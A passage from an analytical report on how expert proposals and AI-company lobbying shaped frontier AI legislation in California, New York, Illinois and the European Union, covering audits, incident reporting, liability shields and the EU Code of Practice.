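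But the bill's penalties were much heavier than the ones that became law. For a model that cost $100 million to train, they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (10 and 30 percent of the training cost). SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

Another proposal that failed, with less attention, would have made cloud computing companies check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. SB 294 and SB 1047 both contained this requirement, but SB 53 does not. Researchers also backed the idea, including Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in an October 2023 paper.

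| Proposal | Early expert support | Companies' position before enactment, or so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Papers from 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft backed the idea | Law in three states |
| Safety framework | METR and Christiano, 2023 | Leading developers had published them | Law in three states |
| Promise to stop in extreme cases | METR, 2023 | 16 companies signed it at Seoul | Not in the state laws |
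| Incident reporting | Bills from 2024, working group in 2025 | Some voluntary disclosure | Law in three states |
| Third-party audit | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Outside testing, but not yearly compliance audits | Law in Illinois |
| Licensing | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it; nobody practised it | Not enacted |
| Strict liability | Weil, 2024 | No comparable practice | Not enacted |
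| Identity checks by cloud companies | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Microsoft supported the idea | Dropped |

Whether companies were already doing what a proposal required predicts fairly well whether it became law. Their stated support does not, since OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for licensing, which has not become law anywhere in the United States. Expert support doesn't predict enactment at all. Anderljung and colleagues backed both outside scrutiny and licensing in one paper, and only outside scrutiny has been enacted in the country.

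### What follows from the pattern

For California in 2025, it is probably close to true that experts wrote the proposals and companies chose which ones passed. The working group had supported the audit clause, the near-miss provision and the stronger updating power, and the September amendments removed all three. The amendments kept Anthropic's idea of a revenue test, in a form even friendlier to smaller firms.

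But companies are more likely to adopt a rule voluntarily if it is cheap to follow, and legislators are more likely to pass a cheap rule whether or not any company has adopted it. Strict liability would also require courts to decide what caused an unfamiliar kind of harm, and a licensing office would need staff who can judge frontier models. Legislators might have rejected both proposals for these reasons even without any lobbying.

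Legislators may also copy companies' practices because they have learned from them. METR hoped that developers' experience with voluntary policies would show regulators which tests and safeguards work. A senator might require a framework because several companies have shown that it is workable, as the expertise view predicts, or because those companies will not fight it, as the demand-side theory predicts. The law would read the same either way, so its text cannot show which theory is right.

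Experts also influenced frameworks before companies accepted them. METR and Christiano helped design the practice that companies adopted and states then required. Without them, developers might still have published safety documents, but perhaps only general principles without thresholds. The demand-side theory can explain why the duty to pause disappeared, but it explains less well why the rest of the law looks so much like METR's outline.

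Eight proposals are too few to settle this by counting, especially as they overlap and three states used nearly the same text. Drafts and private letters would help more. For SB 53, the most useful evidence would be the messages Wiener's office and the governor's office received between the July hearing and 5 September. If companies asked for the audit clause to be removed and staff agreed while still thinking it was workable, that supports the demand-side theory. If staff had concluded that there were too few competent auditors, and would have cut the clause even if no company had complained, the experts' own doubts explain the cut.

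Drafts of the 2023 executive order could show who proposed the threshold of 10^26 operations and whether anyone at a company had seen the number first. Testimony is weaker evidence, since witnesses know that opponents and reporters are listening. It is still useful when witnesses argue against their obvious interests, for example if an auditor tells legislators that audits aren't ready.

A researcher could test where the Illinois audit clause came from, without private documents, by comparing it line by line with the clause that California dropped. If the wording matches, the working group's advice reached Illinois through a text that industry opponents had already defeated. If the clause instead resembles the terms on which developers were already hiring outside testers, it probably came from the developers.

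## What happened when AI companies opposed state bills

Legislators in California and New York passed frontier AI bills over the objections of large developers, and in each state the governor then kept the strongest provisions from becoming law. Illinois went further than either state in 2026 by requiring yearly audits, and its governor signed the bill without demanding changes. One big difference was that OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for such audits, supported the Illinois bill. It is hard to tell whether their support got the bill passed or whether they supported it because they could see it would pass anyway.

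### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that the California State Assembly analysed in June 2024 included third-party audits from 2028 and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

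The Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organisations and individuals eventually took a position, with opponents outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the mayor of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times (2024) names the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, gave it a lukewarm endorsement.

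Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, thought venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies, which made the opposition look bigger than it was. That could explain why so many firms objected to a bill that covered only models costing $100 million or more.

Wiener substantially amended the bill in August. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, and the amended bill would have had developers send their safety measures to the attorney general. He also lowered the legal standard from giving reasonable assurance that a model was safe to taking reasonable care. The bill's supporters explain in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that courts could still have ordered a company to stop dangerous conduct, but only under conditions closer to those in existing law.

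Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It disliked the Frontier Model Division because the agency would have issued detailed guidance and enforced it before anyone had been harmed. After the amendments, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still worried that another state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

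The large developers disagreed about the amended bill, but even the one that came closest to supporting it had wanted the new agency removed. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Senate had enough votes but the Assembly was six short.

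Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model operated in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This objection is reasonable, because a small model that controls a power station could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

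But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on training compute and ignores how people use the model. Model size therefore can't have been his whole reason for vetoing SB 1047. He could answer that a crude test does less damage when the law only makes companies publish plans and report accidents. That seems right to me, but it implies that his main problem with SB 1047 was how much it demanded.

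Adam Kovacevich, who leads the industry group Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto because Newsom regarded technology companies as vital to the state's economy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, gives OpenAI's lobbyists part of the credit in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Newsom's spokesperson told Politico that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI. Neither Calvin nor the spokesperson is neutral, since Calvin had campaigned against OpenAI and the spokesperson's job is to defend Newsom.

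### From the veto to SB 53

SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement, no identity checks by cloud companies and no audits, and its fines are much lower than SB 1047's. This might be because the experts in the working group that Newsom convened after the veto mostly recommended ways to produce and share information.

Newsom's veto probably influenced SB 53 more than the experts' final report did. Wiener's first detailed version of the bill, in early 2025, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It already lacked the ban, the shutdown requirement and the identity checks, and the experts did not publish their final report until June. Wiener had just seen Newsom reject a bill with those provisions, and Newsom would still be in office to reject the next one.

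The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* records that the California Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. The vote is weak evidence about support for safety frameworks, because Wiener added them in July, after the bill had moved to the Assembly.

The experts' report explains what legislators added to the bill that summer much better than what they left out. They added an audit requirement that the report favoured, then removed it in September to satisfy opponents. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the late amendments also cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and relaxed incident reporting, after technology lobbyists had complained to Wiener about earlier drafts.

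The newspaper asked for the correspondence that might show who requested each change. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release it. California's open records law for the Legislature exempts lawmakers' letters, so the best evidence about these amendments may stay private.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. The lobbying makes its support harder to interpret, because a company that endorses a bill it helped shape may have been persuaded that the rules were needed or may have got the rules it wanted.

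The experts probably had more influence on whether the bill became law than on what it left out. Newsom had chosen the working group himself, so it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill he could present as its advice. He signed it, and in January 2026 called it "a template for the nation".

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, although NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, had lobbied against it. Of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it. A large majority of the letters about California's bill had opposed it, but that bill also passed, and both bills then met resistance from their states' governors.

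A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill. The governor can also negotiate changes with legislators in private, known as chapter amendments, and sign the bill on condition that they pass them later. Opponents of the RAISE Act therefore had six months to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. By November they were pressing her to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

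The American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 re-election campaign. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought her nearly $250,000, and AI experts and software engineers attended. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, who leads the industry group Tech:NYC. Tech:NYC and a super PAC backed by Conway had both lobbied against the bill. People on both sides were helping Hochul's campaign, and only a full record of the amounts would show whether opponents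 gave more.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and the sponsors introduced the agreed amendment on 8 January. The amendment was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky models, cut the fines, and made the law cover companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on training. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions friendliest to industry are about 95 percent the same as California's text.

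When New York amended the RAISE Act, it copied twelve lines from California that changed what developers have to report. The original act would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. Gounardes's office considered such a theft enough of a warning sign to justify a report. Under the amended law, developers have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but the deadline is much less useful if it starts after the harm has occurred.

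Industry pressure probably explains why the ban on releasing a product was dropped better than a wish for uniform state laws does. Hochul may have wanted uniformity, since companies had complained about conflicting state laws and California had already enacted its version. But the final New York law still differs from California's in its reporting deadline, registration requirement and rulemaking office, so uniformity doesn't fully explain the change. Those remaining differences burden developers much less than the ban would have.

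The sponsors also had some power, because the original law would have taken effect as signed if the legislature had failed to pass the amendment by 19 March 2026. The legislature passed it anyway. Breaking the deal would have given Hochul good reason to veto the next bill instead of trusting legislators to amend it. Gounardes called the deal a pragmatic compromise and said his side had argued against adopting California's approach but could not persuade the governor's office.

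### The liability shield that OpenAI backed

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. According to PPC Land (2026), a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing a model, and would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also have complied by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

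If a developer carelessly released a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed 100 people, the victims' families could hold the developer liable under ordinary law by proving the carelessness. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents would owe them nothing unless they could prove recklessness or intent, which is much harder. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the law does not usually set such a low standard for highly dangerous activities.

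OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and the company's head of state relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children.

OpenAI changed its position within about a month. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces her explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety and could help align state rules with future national ones. She said the company had been "silent" about the liability protection and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

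That explanation is hard to accept in full. The liability protection was the main purpose of SB 3444, and publishing safety documents was the condition for getting it. When Wired asked about the bill in April, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm. The quoted statement did not exclude the liability provision.

OpenAI was also giving up something it probably couldn't get. Cunningham had already said that the final bill was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability. The Secure AI Project, one of the nonprofits behind SB 53, said its poll found that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An advocacy group's poll on its own issue deserves some caution, but Cunningham's statement suggests he expected the provision to be unpopular.

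### The first annual audit mandate

SB 315, the bill that OpenAI now endorsed, grew out of SB 3261. It closely follows the California and New York laws but adds the yearly audits. An earlier Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, had already included third-party audits. A draft of the RAISE Act also included them until industry opposition led to their removal, according to a report by the newsletter Transformer that Miller quotes.

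| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe covered | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Safety plan | Published in return for protection from lawsuits | Required, with fines for breaking it |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Lawsuits over catastrophes | Blocked unless the developer was reckless or meant the harm | Existing rights unchanged |
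| OpenAI | Backed the bill, then disavowed the shield | Supported |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported |
| Result | Not enacted | Signed in July 2026 |

The damage figure for SB 315 comes from the statute. WTOP gives it as $1 million, which is implausibly low as a threshold for a catastrophe. In the same story, WTOP reports that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins (2026) find no equivalent of the Illinois audit rule in New York or California.

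Two industry groups opposed the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called them an expensive requirement for start-ups (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor.

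Kudon's objection was weak as applied to the audits, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor. It was stronger against the rest of the Illinois bill. When a company modifies a model, the bill counts the computing power used to train the original, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model could qualify as a frontier developer. It would not need an audit, but would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

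Senators then amended the bill in response to recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Schweikert lists these four together and does not say who asked for which change. The amendments did the following:

- set qualifications for auditors and described what an audit must include
- let developers protect confidential information during an audit
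- added requirements to the safety framework
- required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees
- postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028
- stated that the Act creates no private right to sue over violations

Auditors must now have relevant expertise and experience of working with people who understand frontier models, which addresses Curran's complaint about his neighbour. TechNet kept objecting after the amendments because there were still no national standards to apply.

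The delay is smaller than press reports of a 2028 start suggest. The Act takes effect in January 2027, when developers must start reporting incidents, publishing transparency reports and filing disclosure statements. Safety frameworks and audits become mandatory a year later. Postponing the frameworks does the public little harm, because California already requires them from the same companies. Postponing the audits matters, though MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that it gives people time to build the expertise needed.

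The clause on private lawsuits is also narrower than it sounds. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and might try to use the company's failure to follow its safety plan as evidence. SB 3444 would have blocked most such lawsuits after a catastrophe.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, with only Republicans against, and the House passed it 110–0. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), Didech says he kept the audits because House legal staff and a group of legislators had checked whether anyone could carry them out and found that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could. Less than a year earlier, California's legislators had faced similar doubts about auditors and removed their audit clause.

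### Why OpenAI accepted the audits

OpenAI's support surprised some of its critics. Calvin told Politico that he would have expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. The weak-rules account makes the same prediction, which was wrong in this case.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave Politico two reasons for the company's approach. The first was that Congress was deadlocked, so OpenAI wanted large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard. Lehane calls this plan "reverse federalism" and modelled it on the technology industry's earlier success in getting similar privacy laws through many states. The second was that relatively strong safety rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

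Lehane thought California, New York and Illinois would have regulated AI whatever OpenAI did, and that the only question was what kind of rules they would adopt. If he was right, OpenAI's endorsement shows what the company could tolerate, and legislators might have passed audit requirements without it.

The audits are also fairly tolerable to companies, because they test only whether companies follow the law and their own plans. In a Capitol News Illinois story, Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, says the next step would be for outsiders to help judge whether models are ready for release.

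OpenAI seems to want to limit how far states go. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company lists independent audits among the essential parts of a state law, but warns of "policy creep" if states add much more. It also argues that the federal government should conduct highly technical reviews of models. Its support for SB 315 is thus consistent with accepting a moderate rule to discourage a stricter one. That support is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation altogether or as a complete shift to the safety advocates' position.

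California has since moved towards audits again. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI supported them, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Neither law requires developers to buy audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later Newsom issued an order to explore placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch" for AI. The kill switch resembles the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom had evidently become more willing to consider such ideas, though the order is far from a binding rule.

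### Industry positions and outcomes

The table sorts the main provisions by industry's position. "Against" means that the companies and associations known to have taken a position on a provision mostly opposed it. The classification is rough because some developers never published a position and may have let their trade associations argue for them.

| Industry stance | Provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
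| Against | Frontier Model Division in SB 1047 | Removed before the bill passed |
| Against | Audits in SB 53 | Removed before the bill passed |
| Against | Ban on unreasonably risky models in the RAISE Act | Passed, then removed in a deal with the governor |
| Against | Reporting stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, in the RAISE Act | Passed, then removed in the same deal |
| Divided | SB 1047 after the August amendments | Passed, then vetoed |
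| Divided | Liability shield in SB 3444 | Not enacted |
| Divided | Yearly audits in SB 315 | Enacted |
| Divided | Standards for auditors in California, 2026 | Enacted, with no duty to be audited |
| Accepting | Published safety frameworks | Enacted in three states |
| Accepting | Reporting of incidents after harm | Enacted in three states |

None of the four provisions that industry mostly opposed survived, which supports the demand-side theory. The expertise view can still explain why legislators passed two of them, but not why both disappeared before they took effect.

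AI companies were divided over some bills. Audit requirements succeeded in Illinois after failing in California, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported them. SB 1047 had only Anthropic's cautious approval and Musk's endorsement, while Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Division within the industry therefore seems to help a bill more when the companies that will have to pay for it are among its supporters. Over SB 3444, the division hurt OpenAI because a rival developer was telling legislators that the shield was bad policy.

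The table's ten rows are weaker evidence than their number implies. A company's position can depend on what it expects to happen, as Lehane's comments indicate, and a provision may become acceptable only after legislators have weakened it. Incident reporting appears twice because industry resisted reporting early warnings but accepted reporting actual harm. "Accepting" therefore partly describes the outcome of the dispute.

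Other things changed between 2024 and 2026 besides the companies' positions. Models became more capable, legislators gained a California law to copy, and voters heard more about AI. Illinois might therefore have required audits even if OpenAI had stayed neutral. Pritzker may also have worried less than Newsom about driving away frontier developers, since most are based in California.

The three states are not independent tests, because New York Governor Kathy Hochul started from California's text and Illinois started from both earlier laws. All three now require developers to report stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured, mostly because California made that choice in September 2025. Many companies, trade associations and nonprofits also took part in more than one of the fights and learned from the earlier ones.

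More states may soon join them without adding much evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If legislators there also copy California's law, that will mainly show that its text is convenient. A Republican-led state that wrote its own bill would be a better test. Lehane expects Republican-led states to emphasize children's safety more, which would give companies different demands to fight over and could bring in campaigners who had no part in SB 1047.

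## How lobbying shaped the European rules for general-purpose AI

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked the European Union to let companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly regulate themselves. About three weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for those companies, with fines for breaking them. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and two of them had promising AI companies to protect, so the demand-side theory would probably have predicted a different result. Companies seem to have had more success afterwards, when experts were writing the details into a Code of Practice.

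### Where groups can influence a European law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. It usually publishes its ideas and asks for comments first, so companies and campaigners can try to influence a proposal before the Commission drafts it. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, then amend the proposal. A company that fails to persuade members of Parliament can still ask its own government to seek changes in the Council. The three institutions settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

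Lawmakers often leave the details of a law to others. Under the AI Act, European standards bodies write technical standards for high-risk systems, and many of their committee members work for companies. Outside experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Groups that lost the argument over the law can try again at these later stages, and those that can pay specialists to attend meetings for months or years have an advantage.

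### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission published a White Paper and received 1,216 responses to it between February and June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used these responses to compare what businesses and other groups wanted. They excluded responses from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and unidentified senders, which left 505.

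The questionnaire asked organisations to rate the importance of worries about AI, such as danger to safety or discrimination, and of legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. Tallberg and colleagues averaged six answers on each subject, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives their estimates, which leave out organisations that skipped too many questions.

| Group | Responses in sample | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
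|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else, as the demand-side theory predicts, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements above "important". Technology companies did not clearly differ from other businesses, and location mattered more. Businesses in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors scored about 4.4 on support for strict rules, against 4.1 in those with the strongest.

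The 2020 questionnaire scores are better evidence of how groups differed than of how much regulation any of them would accept. A company risks nothing by saying in a questionnaire that human oversight is important. In June 2023, after Parliament had adopted a detailed text, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) tried to find out which views made it into the law. Lake kept 326 of 440 position papers from the same consultation, excluding the rest for language or length. A program then used rules Lake had written by hand to find the sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9 percent of the total, and sorted them by theme. Lake grouped papers with similar emphases into six clusters and measured how closely each cluster matched the White Paper and the final Act.

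The clusters mixed different types of organisation. The largest included companies, universities, NGOs and public bodies, and focused on technical governance, such as standards, certification and risk assessment. Its match with the official text declined least between the White Paper and the Act. The match declined most for the clusters that emphasised innovation or industry's concerns, although companies and business associations wrote about 70 percent of the papers in the industry cluster. Lake concludes that EU lawmaking selects ideas that drafters can turn into enforceable duties, regardless of who proposed them.

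This result is only weak evidence against the demand-side theory. A White Paper discusses goals and a regulation assigns duties, so the Act would contain more about oversight and less about innovation even if nobody had lobbied. The method also misses a lobbyist's most valuable kind of success, because if a company persuades legislators to delete a duty, the final text contains no sentence about it for a program to match. Lake argues that later bargaining can't explain the pattern because the Commission's proposal already showed it, but the thesis compares only the White Paper and the final Act.

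Lake cautions that matching text shows agreement but not influence. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill presents the same problem. Both studies use opinions from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT became popular, so they provide almost no evidence about who shaped the rules for general-purpose models.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use. A system for choosing job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, while a spam filter did not. A model that can write poetry, screen applicants and explain chemistry has no single intended use, so its maker would have had few duties under the proposal.

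The member states added rules for general-purpose systems to their position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though they had been discussing the subject for about a year. Parliament went further in June 2023 with a text that would have required the makers of foundation models, its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks, to assess and reduce risks before release. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Time magazine report that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation.

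France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the codes would initially have carried no sanctions. Developers would have had to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and opposed what they called "un-tested norms" in the passages TechInformed quotes.

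The AI companies Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had pressed for this approach. Mistral had especially good access to the French government because Cédric O, an adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Both companies were much smaller than OpenAI and Google, and they worried that compliance costs would stop them from catching up. The governments may also have sincerely wanted Europe to have its own AI developers, so their support for the companies' position doesn't by itself show that the companies had captured them.

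Critics of the joint paper argued that it put responsibility on the wrong businesses. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model can test the chatbot, but it usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model or remove a dangerous ability. A fault in the model may affect a thousand such firms, and it is much cheaper for one developer to fix it. AI experts warned the German government in a letter on 28 November that leaving foundation models out of the rules would be a historic failure. Critics also objected that a code with no outside checks or penalties would amount to a statement of good intentions.

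Voting rules made the three governments weaker than their size suggests. At least four member states must vote against a law to block it in the Council, so the three needed a fourth. Parliament also had to agree to the final text, and its negotiators insisted on binding duties. The December 2023 agreement included these duties, and all 27 governments approved it two months later.

But Mistral and Aleph Alpha still did well under the Act. Its heaviest duties start at a threshold that probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had reached in late 2023. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, as Mistral often did, are also exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act also kept the codes that the governments had wanted, as a way to comply with binding rules. Interests can explain who avoided the heaviest duties better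 than they can explain why those duties exist.

Public attention probably helped. Tallberg and colleagues say ChatGPT's release made AI and its regulation a subject of broad public debate. By late 2023, failing to regulate the best-known AI products would have embarrassed an institution that was advertising the world's first comprehensive AI law. This fits the conditional view, although we can't test how the negotiations would have gone without ChatGPT.

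### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks (SpringLex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and hacking.

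A model trained above the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, according to the text of Article 51 published by the Future of Life Institute. California's legislators refused to give their state's officials a comparable power.

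These duties go further than the American state laws in requiring a developer to reduce risks, not only to publish a plan and follow it. But they don't specify how much testing is enough or how low a risk must be. Until a European standard exists, *Article 55, EU AI Act* lets providers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and requires those that don't to show the Commission another adequate method. Whoever wrote the code would therefore have a lot of influence over what the law meant in practice.

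### Three drafts and a final Code

The Commission asked thirteen independent experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to draft the Code of Practice. They began work in September 2024 and produced drafts in November, December and March. About a thousand participants, among them developers, academics, governments and campaigners, could comment on the drafts. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

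This gave experts more authority than they usually have in lawmaking, and it resembles the process Haas described for epistemic communities. But the experts knew the Code was voluntary. If they demanded too much, the main developers could refuse to sign and try to show compliance another way.

The drafts of the Code got simpler. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those with systemic-risk models. It dropped the key performance indicators, which measured whether a company had kept its commitments, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final version has twelve commitments, with 40 measures under them by the count of the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The lower number of commitments doesn't prove that the Code became weaker, because the drafters also merged some of them.

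The dispute over which risks to include is more informative. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks developers would have to assess, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that developers can't know everything others will do with a model, so the businesses that apply it should answer for human rights violations. Civil-society groups said the change downgraded fundamental rights.

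The drafters' reason is respectable, but it closely resembles what France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023. It is also unclear why this reason applies to discrimination and not to cyberattacks, since a developer doesn't know which of its users are hackers either. One possible answer is that developers can test a model's hacking ability before release, whereas discrimination depends more on the setting, such as which applicants an employer wants to compare.

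The final Code is a compromise. Developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks from their models, including risks to fundamental rights. This leaves them more discretion over risks to rights than over risks from weapons. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that members of Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

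Outside evaluation stayed in the Code through drafting, though it was controversial. The first draft referred generally to independent experts assessing risks throughout a model's life. The third draft specified external assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before release. The final Code requires outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

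The second exception could matter a great deal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. A developer that doesn't want outside testing may be able to use this shortage as a fairly easy excuse, even though it could presumably find an evaluator if it wanted one.

### Complaints about access to the drafters

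Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Developers could attend separate workshops with the expert chairs, while most other participants had to compete for attention in meetings of hundreds of people. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

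Some of this inequality came from the law itself. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Consulting developers separately also makes sense, since they know which tests they can run and may not discuss security weaknesses in front of rivals. But they can use these meetings to exaggerate the cost of complying with a duty, and other participants aren't there to correct them.

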